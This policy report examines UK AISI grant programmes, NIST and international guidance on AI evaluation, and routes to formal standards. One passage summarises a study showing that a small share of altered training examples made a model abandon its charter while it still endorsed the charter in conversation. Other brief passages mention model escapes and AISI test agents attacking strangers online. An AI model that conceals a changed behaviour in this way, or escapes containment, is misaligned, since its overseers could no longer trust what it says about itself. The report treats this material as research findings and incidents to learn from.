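Paying in arrears protects public money, but a small non-profit must find money for salaries before it receives any of the grant. AISI can make one advance payment in exceptional cases. The credits cover more cloud computing and access to models through developers' interfaces than most academics can afford, but the published offer does not include unreleased models.

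The last step happens too early to show whether a project was useful, because a team can deliver everything it promised before any tester or regulator has read the results.

### Twenty grants for systemic safety

UK AISI has completed the selection for two large programmes:

| | Systemic Safety grants | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | May 2024 | July 2025 |
| Winners named | April 2025 | February 2026 |
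| Applications | More than 300 | More than 800 |
| Shortlisted | 82 | 101 |
| Funded | 20 | 60 |
| Size of each grant | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Total | About £4 million for the first phase | £27 million |

The first programme dealt with harm that depends on where people use AI, such as in a hospital or a bank, as well as on the model itself. Ministers announced up to £8.5 million for it at the Seoul summit, according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported that £4 million would go to a first phase, with more money in later ones. Applications opened that October. AISI's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* lists the institute's aims as an initial understanding of the risks, a larger research community and some promising remedies to develop in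 later phases.

According to AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, more than 150 outside reviewers drew up the shortlist, an expert panel assessed it, and the institute made the final choice. The winners included a Nottingham project on how to investigate AI incidents and learn from them, a study of AI in high-hazard workplaces by the Health and Safety Executive's research centre, and work at the Alan Turing Institute on AI-generated disinformation during security incidents.

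The government originally called these awards "fast grants", as in AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*. It named the winners more than ten months after the announcement and gave them 12 months to do the work, so their results were due almost two years after the minister's speech.

The projects should have finished in spring 2026. No title on AISI's blog up to late October announces their findings. The teams may well have published through journals and their own universities, so this is weak evidence that the programme failed. But an official who wants to know what £4 million of research found may have to look up 20 projects one by one.

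By the time the winners were known, the institute had opened another scheme, the Challenge Fund, for grants of £50,000 to £200,000. DSIT (2025), then the science department, promised to announce successful projects within 12 weeks and to prioritise work that would not happen without the money. AISI's *Grants* gives a timetable of roughly two to three months from first application to decision, much faster than the earlier programme.

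### The Alignment Project

The second large programme attracted applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It began with just over £15 million, and new partners added £12 million. The Canadian and Australian institutes joined, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and several philanthropic funders. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Each funder could score applications by its own criteria, so a developer may have had some say over which research got its money. Canadian winners receive their grants through CIFAR (Amii, 2026), so a country can help select projects jointly and still pay its own researchers.

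Both programmes funded about 7 per cent of applicants, but the Alignment Project wasted less of the applicants' time. It rejected most of them on the basis of an outline, and 60 of the 101 shortlisted teams got a grant. If AISI kept to its timetable, though, it judged about 800 outlines in a week, so an unusual idea that needs explaining could easily lose out. The timetable slipped later. AISI had hoped to notify winners by 19 November 2025 and named them publicly three months after that.

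In one project, economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems in check. In another, Stanford researchers are trying to make the outcome of training easier to predict. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, is building a system designed to have no goals of its own. Bengio also helped steer the Singapore Consensus. In such a small field, the people who set research priorities will often also apply for funding, and funders should at least publish those people's interests.

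The Alignment Project and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving funded *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, September 2026), which examined a method that several developers have been exploring. In alignment midtraining, developers train a model on many documents about how a good AI behaves before they teach it to act as an assistant. They hope it will then behave well in situations that its later training did not cover.

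The researchers invented a world in which a model assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a charter with rules about fairness or by picking the cheapest crew. They trained a model on 190 million tokens of text about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the cheapest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. The researchers then repeated the second stage with 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, changed to favour profit. The model then followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, but in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before. A developer that checked the model only by talking to it would have missed the change.

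This warning is useful but has limits. The main setting is simple and fictional, the researchers mostly ran each condition once, and they expect that developers have better methods than the public ones they copied. Encouragingly, the team evidently had room to take up new questions, since the work it responds to includes studies by OpenAI and Anthropic from March and May 2026, after AISI had announced the grants.

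Sustaining the funding from one round to the next has been harder. In February 2026, AISI said applications for another round would open that summer. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute still expected to offer other academic grants. A researcher who had spent the spring preparing a proposal would have had to seek other funding.

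### Bounties, contracts and in-house work

In November 2024 AISI tried a quicker method and offered a bounty for new tests of what AI agents can do on their own, such as copying themselves across the internet. It also wanted better scaffolds for those agents. Entrants first submitted a design. Those whose test designs were accepted received £2,000 for computing and built the test to AISI's standard. A successful test would earn £3,000 to £15,000, based on £100 to £200 per hour of development. Finished work was due just over four months after the launch.

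A bounty is good for buying a well-defined product from people an institute doesn't know. But entrants who miss the standard may go unpaid, which puts off people who cannot afford that risk. A related bounty pays people to find dangers in existing AI systems. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, expects these bounties to produce vivid examples and a few new insights, and to identify talented people. It sees them as a backup to expert testing.

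With a contract, an institute pays a chosen supplier for a specified piece of work. In Germany, the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis commissioned and supervised *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) as part of a project funded by the federal research ministry. The client got a single report on a subject it had chosen. UK AISI used grants to study some of the same questions, and several of its systemic safety projects look at how AI agents compete or cooperate. Several independent teams are more likely to notice each other's mistakes, but a single report is easier for an official to use.

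| Method | Speed | Institute's control | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Months to choose, then usually a year or more | Sets the subject; researchers choose the method | High, since academics normally publish |
| Contract | Weeks or months, once there is a supplier | Specifies the product | Depends on the contract |
| Bounty | About four months in AISI's case | Sets the standard; entrants choose how to meet it | Anyone can enter, but some tests must stay secret |
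| In-house work | Days to months | Almost complete | The institute decides what to publish |

In-house work is the only realistic choice when a model has just come out, as Kimi K3 had when the British and American institutes assessed it.

Grants could be faster. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a private call for proposals worth about $10 million, promises a first reply within four weeks and a decision within eight. A public body has to carry out more checks and, in the Alignment Project, satisfy several funders, which explains some of the difference but probably not all of it. Companies can also offer computing directly. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models, though researchers can spend them only on the company's own platform.

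### What is left after 18 months

Suppose a grant lasts 18 months, and the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in early 2026. Over the life of the grant, that length grows by this factor:

**2^(18 / 4.7) ≈ 14**

If choosing the winner takes another six months, models at the end of the project can handle tasks about 34 times as long as when the researchers applied. Even at AISI's older estimate of eight months per doubling, the tasks are eight times as long. A project that asks whether a particular model can break into a hospital network, or whether a named safeguard works, will be out of date before it finishes, so such questions belong with in-house staff.

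Questions about people and organisations stay relevant for longer. If operators lose the skill to run a plant without AI, they do so at a human pace, and a good procedure for investigating incidents should still work when the models have changed. Theory can also last if it does not depend on this year's models. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes one such project, in which Ben Van Roy aims to build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. However, an AI system may now reach a theoretical result before a slow researcher does.

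Studies that compare several models are somewhere in between. Baines and colleagues varied model size and the amount of training, so others can check whether the pattern continues in larger models. A test that anyone can rerun also stays useful until models start to get everything right.

A funder can write the agreement in a way that makes usable results more likely. It can set the research question but leave the choice of models open, ask for early findings after six months, and set aside computing time for the team to repeat its main experiment on the newest available model before the final report.

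### Counting use instead of papers

A count of papers rewards a team for splitting one finding into three. It is better to ask who used the work. AISI hopes that its own research will inform governments, shape international protocols and help developers make their models safer. For an outside project, an evaluator could turn these aims into questions to ask a year or two after the grant ends:

- Does an institute now run the test, or has it changed one of its own because of the findings?
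- Has a developer changed or abandoned a training method or a safeguard?
- Has a regulator or a standards body relied on the findings in a decision or a document?

Some valuable uses of research are easy to miss because they produce no visible change. One example would be the midtraining study persuading a developer not to rely on that method. The evaluator therefore has to ask the intended users how they used the results, and it helps if the grant agreement named those users at the start.

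The evaluator also needs to know what would have happened without the money. The Alignment Project shortlisted 41 teams that it did not fund. Some of them probably found money elsewhere, and AISI could compare how the ideas of the unfunded and funded teams turned out. The funded teams should do better anyway because the panel preferred them, so the fairest comparison is between teams just above and just below the funding cutoff.

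No post title on AISI's blog up to late October 2026 suggests evidence of this kind for the Systemic Safety grants, the Challenge Fund, the bounty or the Alignment Project. The published figures are mostly numbers of applications and countries and amounts in pounds, which measure interest and spending. It is too early to expect much more from the Alignment Project. The Systemic Safety projects have had time to finish, and emailing the hospitals, regulators and companies they were meant to help would be an easy way to start gathering this evidence.

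## Writing test methods into public guidance

Other laboratories can repeat an institute's test only if someone writes down how it works, including routine details such as how many attempts the model had. Institutes follow roughly the same process to turn methods into guidance. Staff collect what good testers already do, write a draft, invite comments, revise the draft and publish a final version. Ideally, they also find out who uses it.

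Testers needed guidance. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, found problems with how well they measured what their designers intended. The first of its eight recommendations is to define what is being measured. In a list of open questions about AI measurement, NIST cites the US centre's observation that some published benchmark results lack even error bars.

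### NIST AI 800-2

The most detailed American guidance on testing is AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which the US centre released as a draft on 30 January 2026. It covers automated tests of models and agents, and is mainly for technical staff at companies that build or use AI and at outside testing organisations. It draws on the centre's work with American developers on frontier models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that automated tests are common and can be particularly useful to organisations short of time or expertise.

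The draft has nine practices in three groups. To see how they fit together, suppose a tax office wants to choose between two models for answering taxpayers' questions:

| Practice | What the tax office might do |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Define the objective | Decide that it wants to know which model gives more correct answers |
| 1.2 Select benchmarks | Check that the test questions resemble those taxpayers ask |
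| 2.1 Design the protocol | Fix the prompts, the number of attempts and the grading rules |
| 2.2 Write the code | Label each version, so that it can trace a score to the program that produced it |
| 2.3 Run the test and track results | Try a few questions first, then save the full record of every run |
| 2.4 Debug | Read the failed answers and find that the program marked "£1,000" wrong because it expected "1000" |
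| 3.1 Analyse the results | Calculate a margin of error for the difference between the models |
| 3.2 Share details and data | Publish the settings and the result for each question |
| 3.3 Report qualified claims | State that one model did better on these questions, without calling it safe for tax advice |

Practice 3.3 probably matters most to people who never run tests. A minister who reads that a model scored 95 per cent on tax questions may assume it also keeps taxpayers' data private, which the test did not measure.

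### What commenters wanted changed

The comment period lasted 60 days and ended on 31 March 2026. The centre asked which practices were missing or wrong, which were established and which were emerging, and when another kind of test would be more useful.

On the last day, researchers at Princeton University submitted their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). They liked the draft's structure but objected that benchmarks measure almost nothing except accuracy. They had studied 14 frontier models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with up to five runs of each task. Between early 2024 and late 2025, they found, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only marginally. They wanted testers to also check whether an agent behaves the same way each time, whether it copes with small changes such as a reworded request, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how much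 damage its failures do.

An invented example shows why the first of these matters. Agents A and B both average 70 per cent on 100 tasks. Agent A always solves the same 70, while Agent B has a 70 per cent chance on every task. After five runs, the number of tasks each has "solved" depends on the counting rule:

| Rule | Agent A | Agent B (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the five runs | 70 | 70 |
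| Solved at least once | 70 | Almost 100 |
| Solved in at least three runs | 70 | 84 |
| Solved every time | 70 | 17 |

The right rule depends on the purpose of the test. A hacker can try again after a failure, so "at least once" suits a test of dangerous abilities. RepliBench used a rule like this. A tax office that lets an agent pay refunds unchecked should use "every time", and Agent B does very badly by that measure. Agent A is also easier to manage, because the office can find out which 30 tasks it fails and give those to people.

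Following the Princeton researchers' advice would make tests more expensive, since five runs cost about five times as much as one. The extra expense seems worthwhile when an agent will act without supervision, but less so for a quick comparison of chatbots. The researchers also warn that mistakes in a benchmark's answer key distort measures of reliability more than measures of accuracy. For example, an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the key is wrong.

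Comment rounds also bring in people who do not build or test AI. A group of civil rights and civil society organisations commended the draft in its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) and hoped to see the work expanded. Some commenters publish their own letters, as these two groups did, but the centre did not plan to publish the feedback it received, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whose arguments led to a change. When NIST asked for comments on another AI draft in August, it said staff might use AI to help summarise or analyse the replies (NIST, 2026).

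AI 800-2 still seems to be a draft. In early December, more than eight months after comments closed, the centre's list of updates showed no final version, although the list may be incomplete.

### Three related documents

The centre has other guidance in progress, and the documents differ in status as well as subject:

| Document | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1 | How developers can manage the risk that people misuse their models | Second public draft, January 2025; comments closed that March |
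| AI 800-4 | Monitoring AI systems after release | Published in 2026 as a report of findings |
| SP 2400-801 | Measuring uplift | First public draft, 24 November 2026; comments until 22 February 2027 |

AI 800-1 is for developers rather than testers. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) describes it as a set of best practices for managing the risk of deliberate misuse. More than a year and a half after its second comment round, there is no obvious final version. AI 800-4 is at an earlier stage. It collects workshop comments from practitioners and research literature on current practices and difficulties, so it is closer to source material for guidance than to a set of instructions.

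The newest draft, SP 2400-801, is called *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, with "SI" in place of "AI" as the president's order requires. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a comment period of 90 days, a month longer than the one for AI 800-2. The longer period makes sense because uplift studies compare people working with and without AI, and people are harder to standardise than benchmark questions. Someone in the group without AI may read an AI-written summary at the top of a search page. People in the other group get better at using the model as the study goes on, and the developer may replace the model before the study ends. Testers who handle these problems differently can get different results for the same model.

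### The Network's route

The Network has no equivalent of NIST's long-established procedures. Its members began by running tests together, in November 2024 and again in February 2025. A third exercise, in July 2025, dealt with AI agents. Singapore's institute led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the part on cyberattacks. The participants tested open and closed models on tasks from public benchmarks. They were more interested in finding problems with the tests than in the models' scores.

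A joint testing exercise can reveal gaps in draft guidance that a comment round would miss. A reader may think an instruction is clear until a team in another country follows it and gets a different score. The teams can then compare their settings and records to find out why.

In February 2026 the Network published a list of key practices and open questions, and in July it finished the best-practice document on automated evaluation. The document builds on AI 800-2 and often refers readers to it for details. This saves work and keeps terms consistent, but finished international guidance now depends on an American draft that may still change.

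The document is for outside evaluators who use existing tests. Its main contribution is on elicitation. Evaluators often try many prompts and then report the result from the best one. NAAIMES says one of the most common and consequential mistakes is to pick the best prompt using the same questions that produce the final score.

The error can be large. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 100 questions, and the model's true success rate is 50 per cent with every prompt. If the random variation in scores is independent across prompts, the best of the 20 will score about 59 per cent. The extra nine points come from chance and would disappear on new questions.

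The remedy is to split the questions into separate sets. The evaluator looks closely at two to five questions to see how the model behaves, uses 70–80 per cent to choose prompts and settings, and keeps the remaining 20–30 per cent for the final test. Testing on fewer questions makes the final score less precise. If a benchmark has 200 questions and the evaluator keeps 50 for the final test, the 95 per cent margin of error for a score near 50 per cent is about 14 points, compared with 7 for all 200. NAAIMES treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with thousands of questions can keep a larger share for the final test.

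The document also deals with a conflict in practice 2.1 of the American draft, between treating all models alike and getting the best from each. Evaluators should always grade every model's answers the same way, but they may give models different prompts to find out what each can do at its best. For open-weight models, they should also record which company ran the model, because some providers run a compressed version that performs worse.

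The exclusions include attacks on safeguards, uplift studies, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. Agents are also outside the scope, although many of the practices apply to them. The Network therefore still had no joint guidance written for agents a year after nine of its members tested them together. AISI reports that agents will get particular attention in the next round. The delay is understandable, since agents raise extra questions about tools and test environments, but agents are also what the institutes worry about most.

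### What to disclose, and what to test

In its paper on disclosure, Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about why and how they ran a test. It makes an exception for details that could help someone cause harm, such as test questions about chemical weapons or cyberattacks, or working methods for getting round a model's safeguards. Evaluators may also keep questions private to keep them out of a model's training data.

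These two reasons for secrecy call for different rules. Once a test becomes too easy, its harmless questions no longer need protection, and the institute can publish them so that others can check the old results. But a question that explains part of a weapon is still dangerous after the test is retired.

The Singaporean paper is about testing complete AI systems. A company's customer-service assistant, for example, may combine a model that anyone can test with the company's documents, a filter and a refund tool. The model could do well on every benchmark while the assistant pays refunds to the wrong people. Singapore's institute recommends that testers first identify the risks of the particular system, then build a realistic environment and a representative set of cases. They should judge both the result and how the system reached it, using a combination of fixed rules, AI graders and people.

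This kind of test is more useful to the company, but its results are harder to compare. Two banks that run the same benchmark on the same model can discuss any difference in their scores. If each tests its own assistant in a copy of its own computer system, one bank can learn little from the other's score of 90 per cent.

### Guidance for developers

On 12 October 2026, UK AISI moved from advising testers to advising the companies that build frontier models. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out which practices and controls the institute thinks developers most urgently need. Three weeks earlier, the prime minister had told the UN General Assembly that Britain would work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency.

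The institute's main reason is that AI has progressed faster than some of the practices for managing its risks. In particular, risks now appear while a company is still developing a model. Tests shortly before release come too late if the model has already caused trouble inside the company, as happened in the escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer.

UK AISI says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". It wants to develop the practices with companies and other technical bodies, including the US centre, and hopes they could later inform formal standards. The companies' help is valuable because they know best what is technically possible, but they also have an incentive to favour practices they already follow or can adopt cheaply. It would help if the institute published a first version of each practice before negotiations began, so that outsiders could see what changed.

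### Spreading a method through software

An institute can also spread a method by giving away the software that carries it out. UK AISI released Inspect, its toolkit for building and running evaluations, in May 2024, and anyone can use or change the code. Inspect handles the parts of a test that every team would otherwise write for itself, such as scoring answers and keeping logs. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-to-run evaluations.

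More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect, according to AISI. Apollo Research dropped its own software after a three-month trial and now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. METR built its evaluation platform on Inspect, which other governments also use. The Network's document recommends frameworks such as Inspect and Moonshot, a Singaporean toolkit. There is such clear evidence of use after two years for few guidance documents.

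In summer 2026 UK AISI added the Engineering Playbook, which explains the infrastructure needed to run tests. Its five parts cover the evaluation software, the sealed environments that contain agents, the connections to companies' models, the researchers' working platform, and the computing needed to run the largest open-weight models. A new institute can adopt one part or copy the whole design. UK AISI presents the Playbook as a snapshot that it will update, and it soon had to rebuild some of its own environments because of the July incident.

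Test methods released as software spread quickly because following them takes less work than ignoring them. Users tend to keep the default settings, so the person who chooses the default number of attempts may affect more tests than a committee that writes a recommendation. Nobody votes on these choices, although anyone can read the code and propose a change. But if a shared grading program has a fault, ten laboratories may get the same wrong score and take their agreement as confirmation.

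### Guidance that comes too early

Guidance is premature if testers do not yet know which method works. AI graders are a borderline case. NAAIMES advises evaluators to check an AI grader against human judgements on a representative sample, but does not set a minimum level of agreement. The US centre lists how to use and validate these graders among its open questions. NAAIMES's advice is a reasonable stopgap because evaluators already use AI graders, and some checking is better than none.

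A method is probably not ready for firm guidance if competent teams follow the same instructions and get different results, or if each new model requires another exception. NIST has asked commenters to separate established practices from emerging ones, which is a good approach because readers can then see which advice is likely to change.

Waiting for certainty also has a drawback, because models improve in the meantime. At UK AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would have more than quadrupled between the release of AI 800-2 in January and early December. Advice to state a test's purpose and save the records would still be good after such a change, but a recommended token budget would be badly out of date. Such numbers belong in software or a short annex that staff can revise in a week.

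### Guidance that few people follow

Because guidance is voluntary, nobody has to report whether they use it. One way to find out is to check what published tests disclose. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Ghaderi, 2026) did this for eight well-known papers on agent benchmarks and four on older kinds of benchmark. It scored each paper from 0 to 1 on five subjects, including the model's settings, the surrounding software and how agents failed. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the others 0.66. None of the eight agent papers disclosed what it cost to run the model, and none specified the test environment fully enough for others to reproduce it exactly.

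One person did all the scoring in a single pass, so the exact averages are uncertain. The audit also appeared less than four months after the American draft, and well-known papers are likely to predate the draft, so the audit is better evidence that guidance was needed than that people ignored it. Repeating the audit in 2028 with new papers could show whether the scores have risen. A report for NIST on measuring the effects of AI standards takes a similar approach, suggesting ways to identify and measure results before, during and after a standard's development.

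Citations are a weaker sign, because a company can cite a document and ignore most of it. Similar wording is also weak evidence. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) gives advice under the headings "Design", "Run" and "Report", which are close to the three groups in AI 800-2. Anthropic may have followed NIST, or it may have chosen that order independently because it is a natural one. Anthropic's advice covers testing whether a model responds to requests in a harmful way, which the Network's document leaves out.

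Even the institutes do not always follow their own advice. The Network, of which UK AISI is a member, recommended disabling internet access during tests unless it was essential. In the same month, UK AISI was still allowing internet access by default, and its agents attacked strangers over the internet. This was not a clear breach, because the Network was mainly worried about models looking up answers and its document did not cover agents.

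Requests from buyers could be more effective than further reminders in getting testers to follow guidance. NIST says the US centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to support AI evaluation during procurement. If officials asked sellers for test reports that met AI 800-2, companies would have a commercial reason to produce them.

### Guidance with the important parts missing

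Some methods are too dangerous to publish in full. A guide to testing whether a model can help make a virus more infectious would need realistic tasks, and those tasks could help an attacker. If the writers remove them, the remaining advice may be so general that two laboratories can follow it and run entirely different tests. Instructions to use "appropriate" tasks and expert judgement, with no worked example, are a sign of this problem.

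Writers can often replace a dangerous example with a harmless one that has the same structure, such as a protocol for growing ordinary yeast. They can also state what they left out and why, in line with the Canadian paper, and let cleared staff at another institute try the full version. The US centre is working with OpenMined on tests that keep both the questions and the model confidential, which may eventually let more laboratories run such a test without seeing it. NIST expects this research to inform voluntary standards and best practices.

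## Moving from guidance to formal standards

An institute can publish and revise guidance whenever it likes. A formal standard takes longer because people outside the institute have to vote for it, which also gives it more weight. Buyers can name it in contracts, auditors can certify compliance with it, and legislators can refer to it in laws. World Trade Organization rules also encourage countries to base their technical regulations on international standards.

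### The committees

Three committees matter most for AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint subcommittee called JTC 1/SC 42. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, have a joint committee called JTC 21. ETSI, which began as a telecommunications standards body, has a committee on securing AI.

| Committee | Who takes part | Who approves a document | Price to readers |
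|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | Experts nominated by national standards bodies | National bodies, with one vote each | Usually a fee |
| JTC 21 | Experts nominated by European national bodies | European national bodies, with weighted votes | Usually a fee |
| ETSI's committee | ETSI members, including companies, universities and governments | The committee, for a technical specification; national bodies, for a European Standard | Free |

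SC 42 had published 31 standards by August 2024 and was working on 35 more, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). The committee's members propose and approve its projects. Each country has one member, such as the British Standards Institution for the UK, so an AI safety institute cannot join in its own right, but it can advise its national body or get one of its staff nominated as an expert.

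### From proposal to publication

An ISO/IEC standard normally goes through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Members vote on whether to start, and some promise experts | Up to 12 weeks |
| Preparation | A working group writes the draft | Often a year or more |
| Committee | Members comment on the draft | 8 weeks or more per round |
| Enquiry | National bodies comment and vote | 12 weeks |
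| Approval | National bodies hold a final vote, unless the enquiry led to no technical changes | 8 weeks |
| Publication | Editors prepare the final text | About 6 weeks |

Excluding drafting, these steps add up to about 46 weeks. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, an Oxford study by Roberts and Ziosi, reports that ISO projects run for 18, 24 or 36 months in total. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubled every 4.7 months, it would grow about 200-fold in 36 months. Once a standard is published, committees typically revise it every five years, although they can start sooner.

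At the enquiry stage, a draft needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. Abstentions do not count. Suppose 22 of SC 42's 45 participating members vote for a draft, 8 vote against and 15 abstain, and nobody else votes. The draft has 73 per cent support, but the eight opposing members block it because they cast 27 per cent of the votes. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that members from the Global South often abstain, which gives the more active delegations extra power.

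ISO and IEC also have faster routes, including one that lets an outside organisation submit a finished specification for approval. Roberts and Ziosi think these routes are still slow compared with the pace of AI development, and warn that the lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to get their own preferences adopted.

### Harmonised standards and the AI Act

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested to support an EU law. Once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless there is evidence that it does not. This is called a "presumption of conformity". A company may prove compliance in another way, but it then has to persuade the authorities that its method is good enough.

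The AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to be appropriately accurate. A small software company cannot easily tell what "appropriately" means. A harmonised standard can specify what to measure and what records to keep.

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the Act's standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In October 2025 they assigned small drafting groups to finish the most delayed texts, and allowed publication after a successful public enquiry without a separate final vote. The first draft, on quality management, went out for enquiry that month. The two bodies aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026, but a published standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission lists it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's high-risk duties, partly because the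 standards were late.

Roberts and Ziosi report that JTC 21 is adopting some of SC 42's international standards directly, but that others were inadequate for the Act. For example, international standards on risk management mostly help an organisation protect its own objectives, while the Act protects the health, safety and rights of other people. The requested standards mainly cover high-risk uses, and developers of general-purpose models have a separate code of practice.

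### From a British code to a European standard

A British code of practice on the cyber security of AI has become a European Standard. The UK science department first published research on the subject, including surveys and literature reviews, and then drafted a voluntary code with 12 principles. On 15 May 2024 it opened a call for views, according to RPC's *UK’s new AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*. *New AI Cyber Security Code of Practice published* (2025) reports that 80 per cent of respondents supported the department's approach.

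The final code came out on 31 January 2025 with a thirteenth principle, on disposing of data and models safely. The department had worked closely with the National Cyber Security Centre and published a guide with practical examples alongside the code. DSIT's *AI cyber security code of practice* (2025) already gave the number of the ETSI document the code would become, TS 104 223.

ETSI completed that technical specification on 15 April 2025, 74 days after the British launch. ETSI could move quickly because the text was nearly ready and a technical specification needs only the committee's approval. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) has 13 principles in five phases, from secure design to the end of a system's life. The code was now an international body's document and used ETSI's fixed vocabulary, in which "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation.

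The specification listed 21 other documents as "necessary" for applying it, including a beta version of OpenAI's safety framework and a software toolkit from Nvidia. This was a flaw because, taken literally, it meant that a hospital would need OpenAI's plans for managing catastrophic risk to apply the specification to its chatbot.

ETSI corrected this in September 2025, when it sent a draft European Standard, EN 304 223, to national standards bodies for a combined enquiry and vote. The draft kept the 13 principles but moved all 21 documents to a list of optional reading, as the text in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) shows. The draft also referred readers to a companion document on checking whether a system conforms, without which two auditors could disagree about whether the same system passed. The companion was still in development when the standard came out, according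 to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* reports that the national bodies approved the standard. ETSI issued the final version in December 2025. The most important change at this step was that the document became a European Standard, which national bodies have to adopt, withdrawing any national standard that conflicts with it. The draft proposed nine months for this, and Estonia and Slovenia had adopted the standard by early January. The standard grew out of the British code, which DSIT had promised to update to match.

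Moving from the call for views to the European Standard took 19 months, which is quick. The government brought a nearly finished text on a fairly mature subject, and had chosen the standards body before it published the code. The case is less encouraging for tests of frontier models. Principle 9 requires appropriate testing and evaluation, but a developer still needs something like the American or Network guidance to know how to run a good test. EN 304 223 is also not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so a company that follows it gets no presumption of conformity. Estonia's catalogue entry for the ETSI document lists no EU directive or regulation.

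### Supplying the text early

NIST hopes to give standards bodies a similar head start with "zero drafts", which are thorough drafts written before the formal process begins. NIST chooses a topic after asking for suggestions, publishes an outline, and revises a full draft in response to comments. It then submits the revised draft to a standards body, which can change or reject it. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, by project leader Dunietz, lists email, listening sessions held by outside groups, and the NIST consortium among the sources of comments.

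After the pilot began in March 2025, NIST used public comments to choose two of the four topics it had offered. The first is public documentation of models and datasets. In its *Extended Outline* (2025), NIST asked which parts of its templates should be compulsory, and listed its questions in order of importance so that busy reviewers could answer just the first few. A full public draft followed in July 2026, with comments due by 16 September. The second is testing, for which the NIST project page still has only an outline. The planned draft will give organisations a general framework rather than focus on particular test methods.

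Zero drafts have made commenting easier, since anyone can send an email and the submissions go on the public record. It is too early to say whether they save time. The first full draft took 16 months. If NIST submits it in January 2027 and the standards body needs another 18 months, the standard will appear more than three years after the pilot began. Zero drafts should make the drafting stage shorter than usual, but a better draft does not shorten the ballots.

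The US centre launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, leaving more of the writing of standards to others. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three lines of work: supporting industry-led standards, supporting open-source protocols that connect agents to other software, and researching agents' security and identity. NIST asked for comments on agent security by March and on identity by April, and planned listening sessions after that.

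The centre's NIST news list up to late November shows no later milestone for the initiative, but related work has continued elsewhere in the agency. In October, Booth (2026) published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post in a NIST series on how agents identify themselves and get permission to act.

The protocols will probably advance faster than the security standards. A company that sells agents wants them to work with other firms' calendars and payment systems, so it has a commercial reason to agree on a protocol. It has less reason to pay for controls that mainly protect strangers.

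### Should standards bodies leave the frontier alone?

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people who write AI standards, use them or work for competing bodies. They argue that standards bodies should deal with well-established, "trailing-edge" matters, such as how a company organises its risk management, and leave "leading-edge" matters, such as how to test the newest models, to faster partners. These partners would include AI safety institutes and industry groups such as MLCommons, which produces benchmarks. The formal standard would describe the process, and a partner's technical specification would supply the details.

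Their test case was fairness in language models, where time is only part of the problem. A US rule of thumb treats hiring as suspect if one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the most successful group's. If an employer hires 50 per cent of male applicants, it should hire at least 40 per cent of female applicants. One interviewee said that a standard based on this rule would be illegal to use in Britain, a disagreement that more meetings between engineers would not resolve.

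Roberts and Ziosi also consider letting newer organisations completely replace the older standards bodies, as happened with internet standards. They reject this because internet companies needed common protocols for their products to work, whereas safety standards mostly protect other people. Companies therefore need outside pressure to follow safety standards, and the older bodies already have links with regulators and certifiers.

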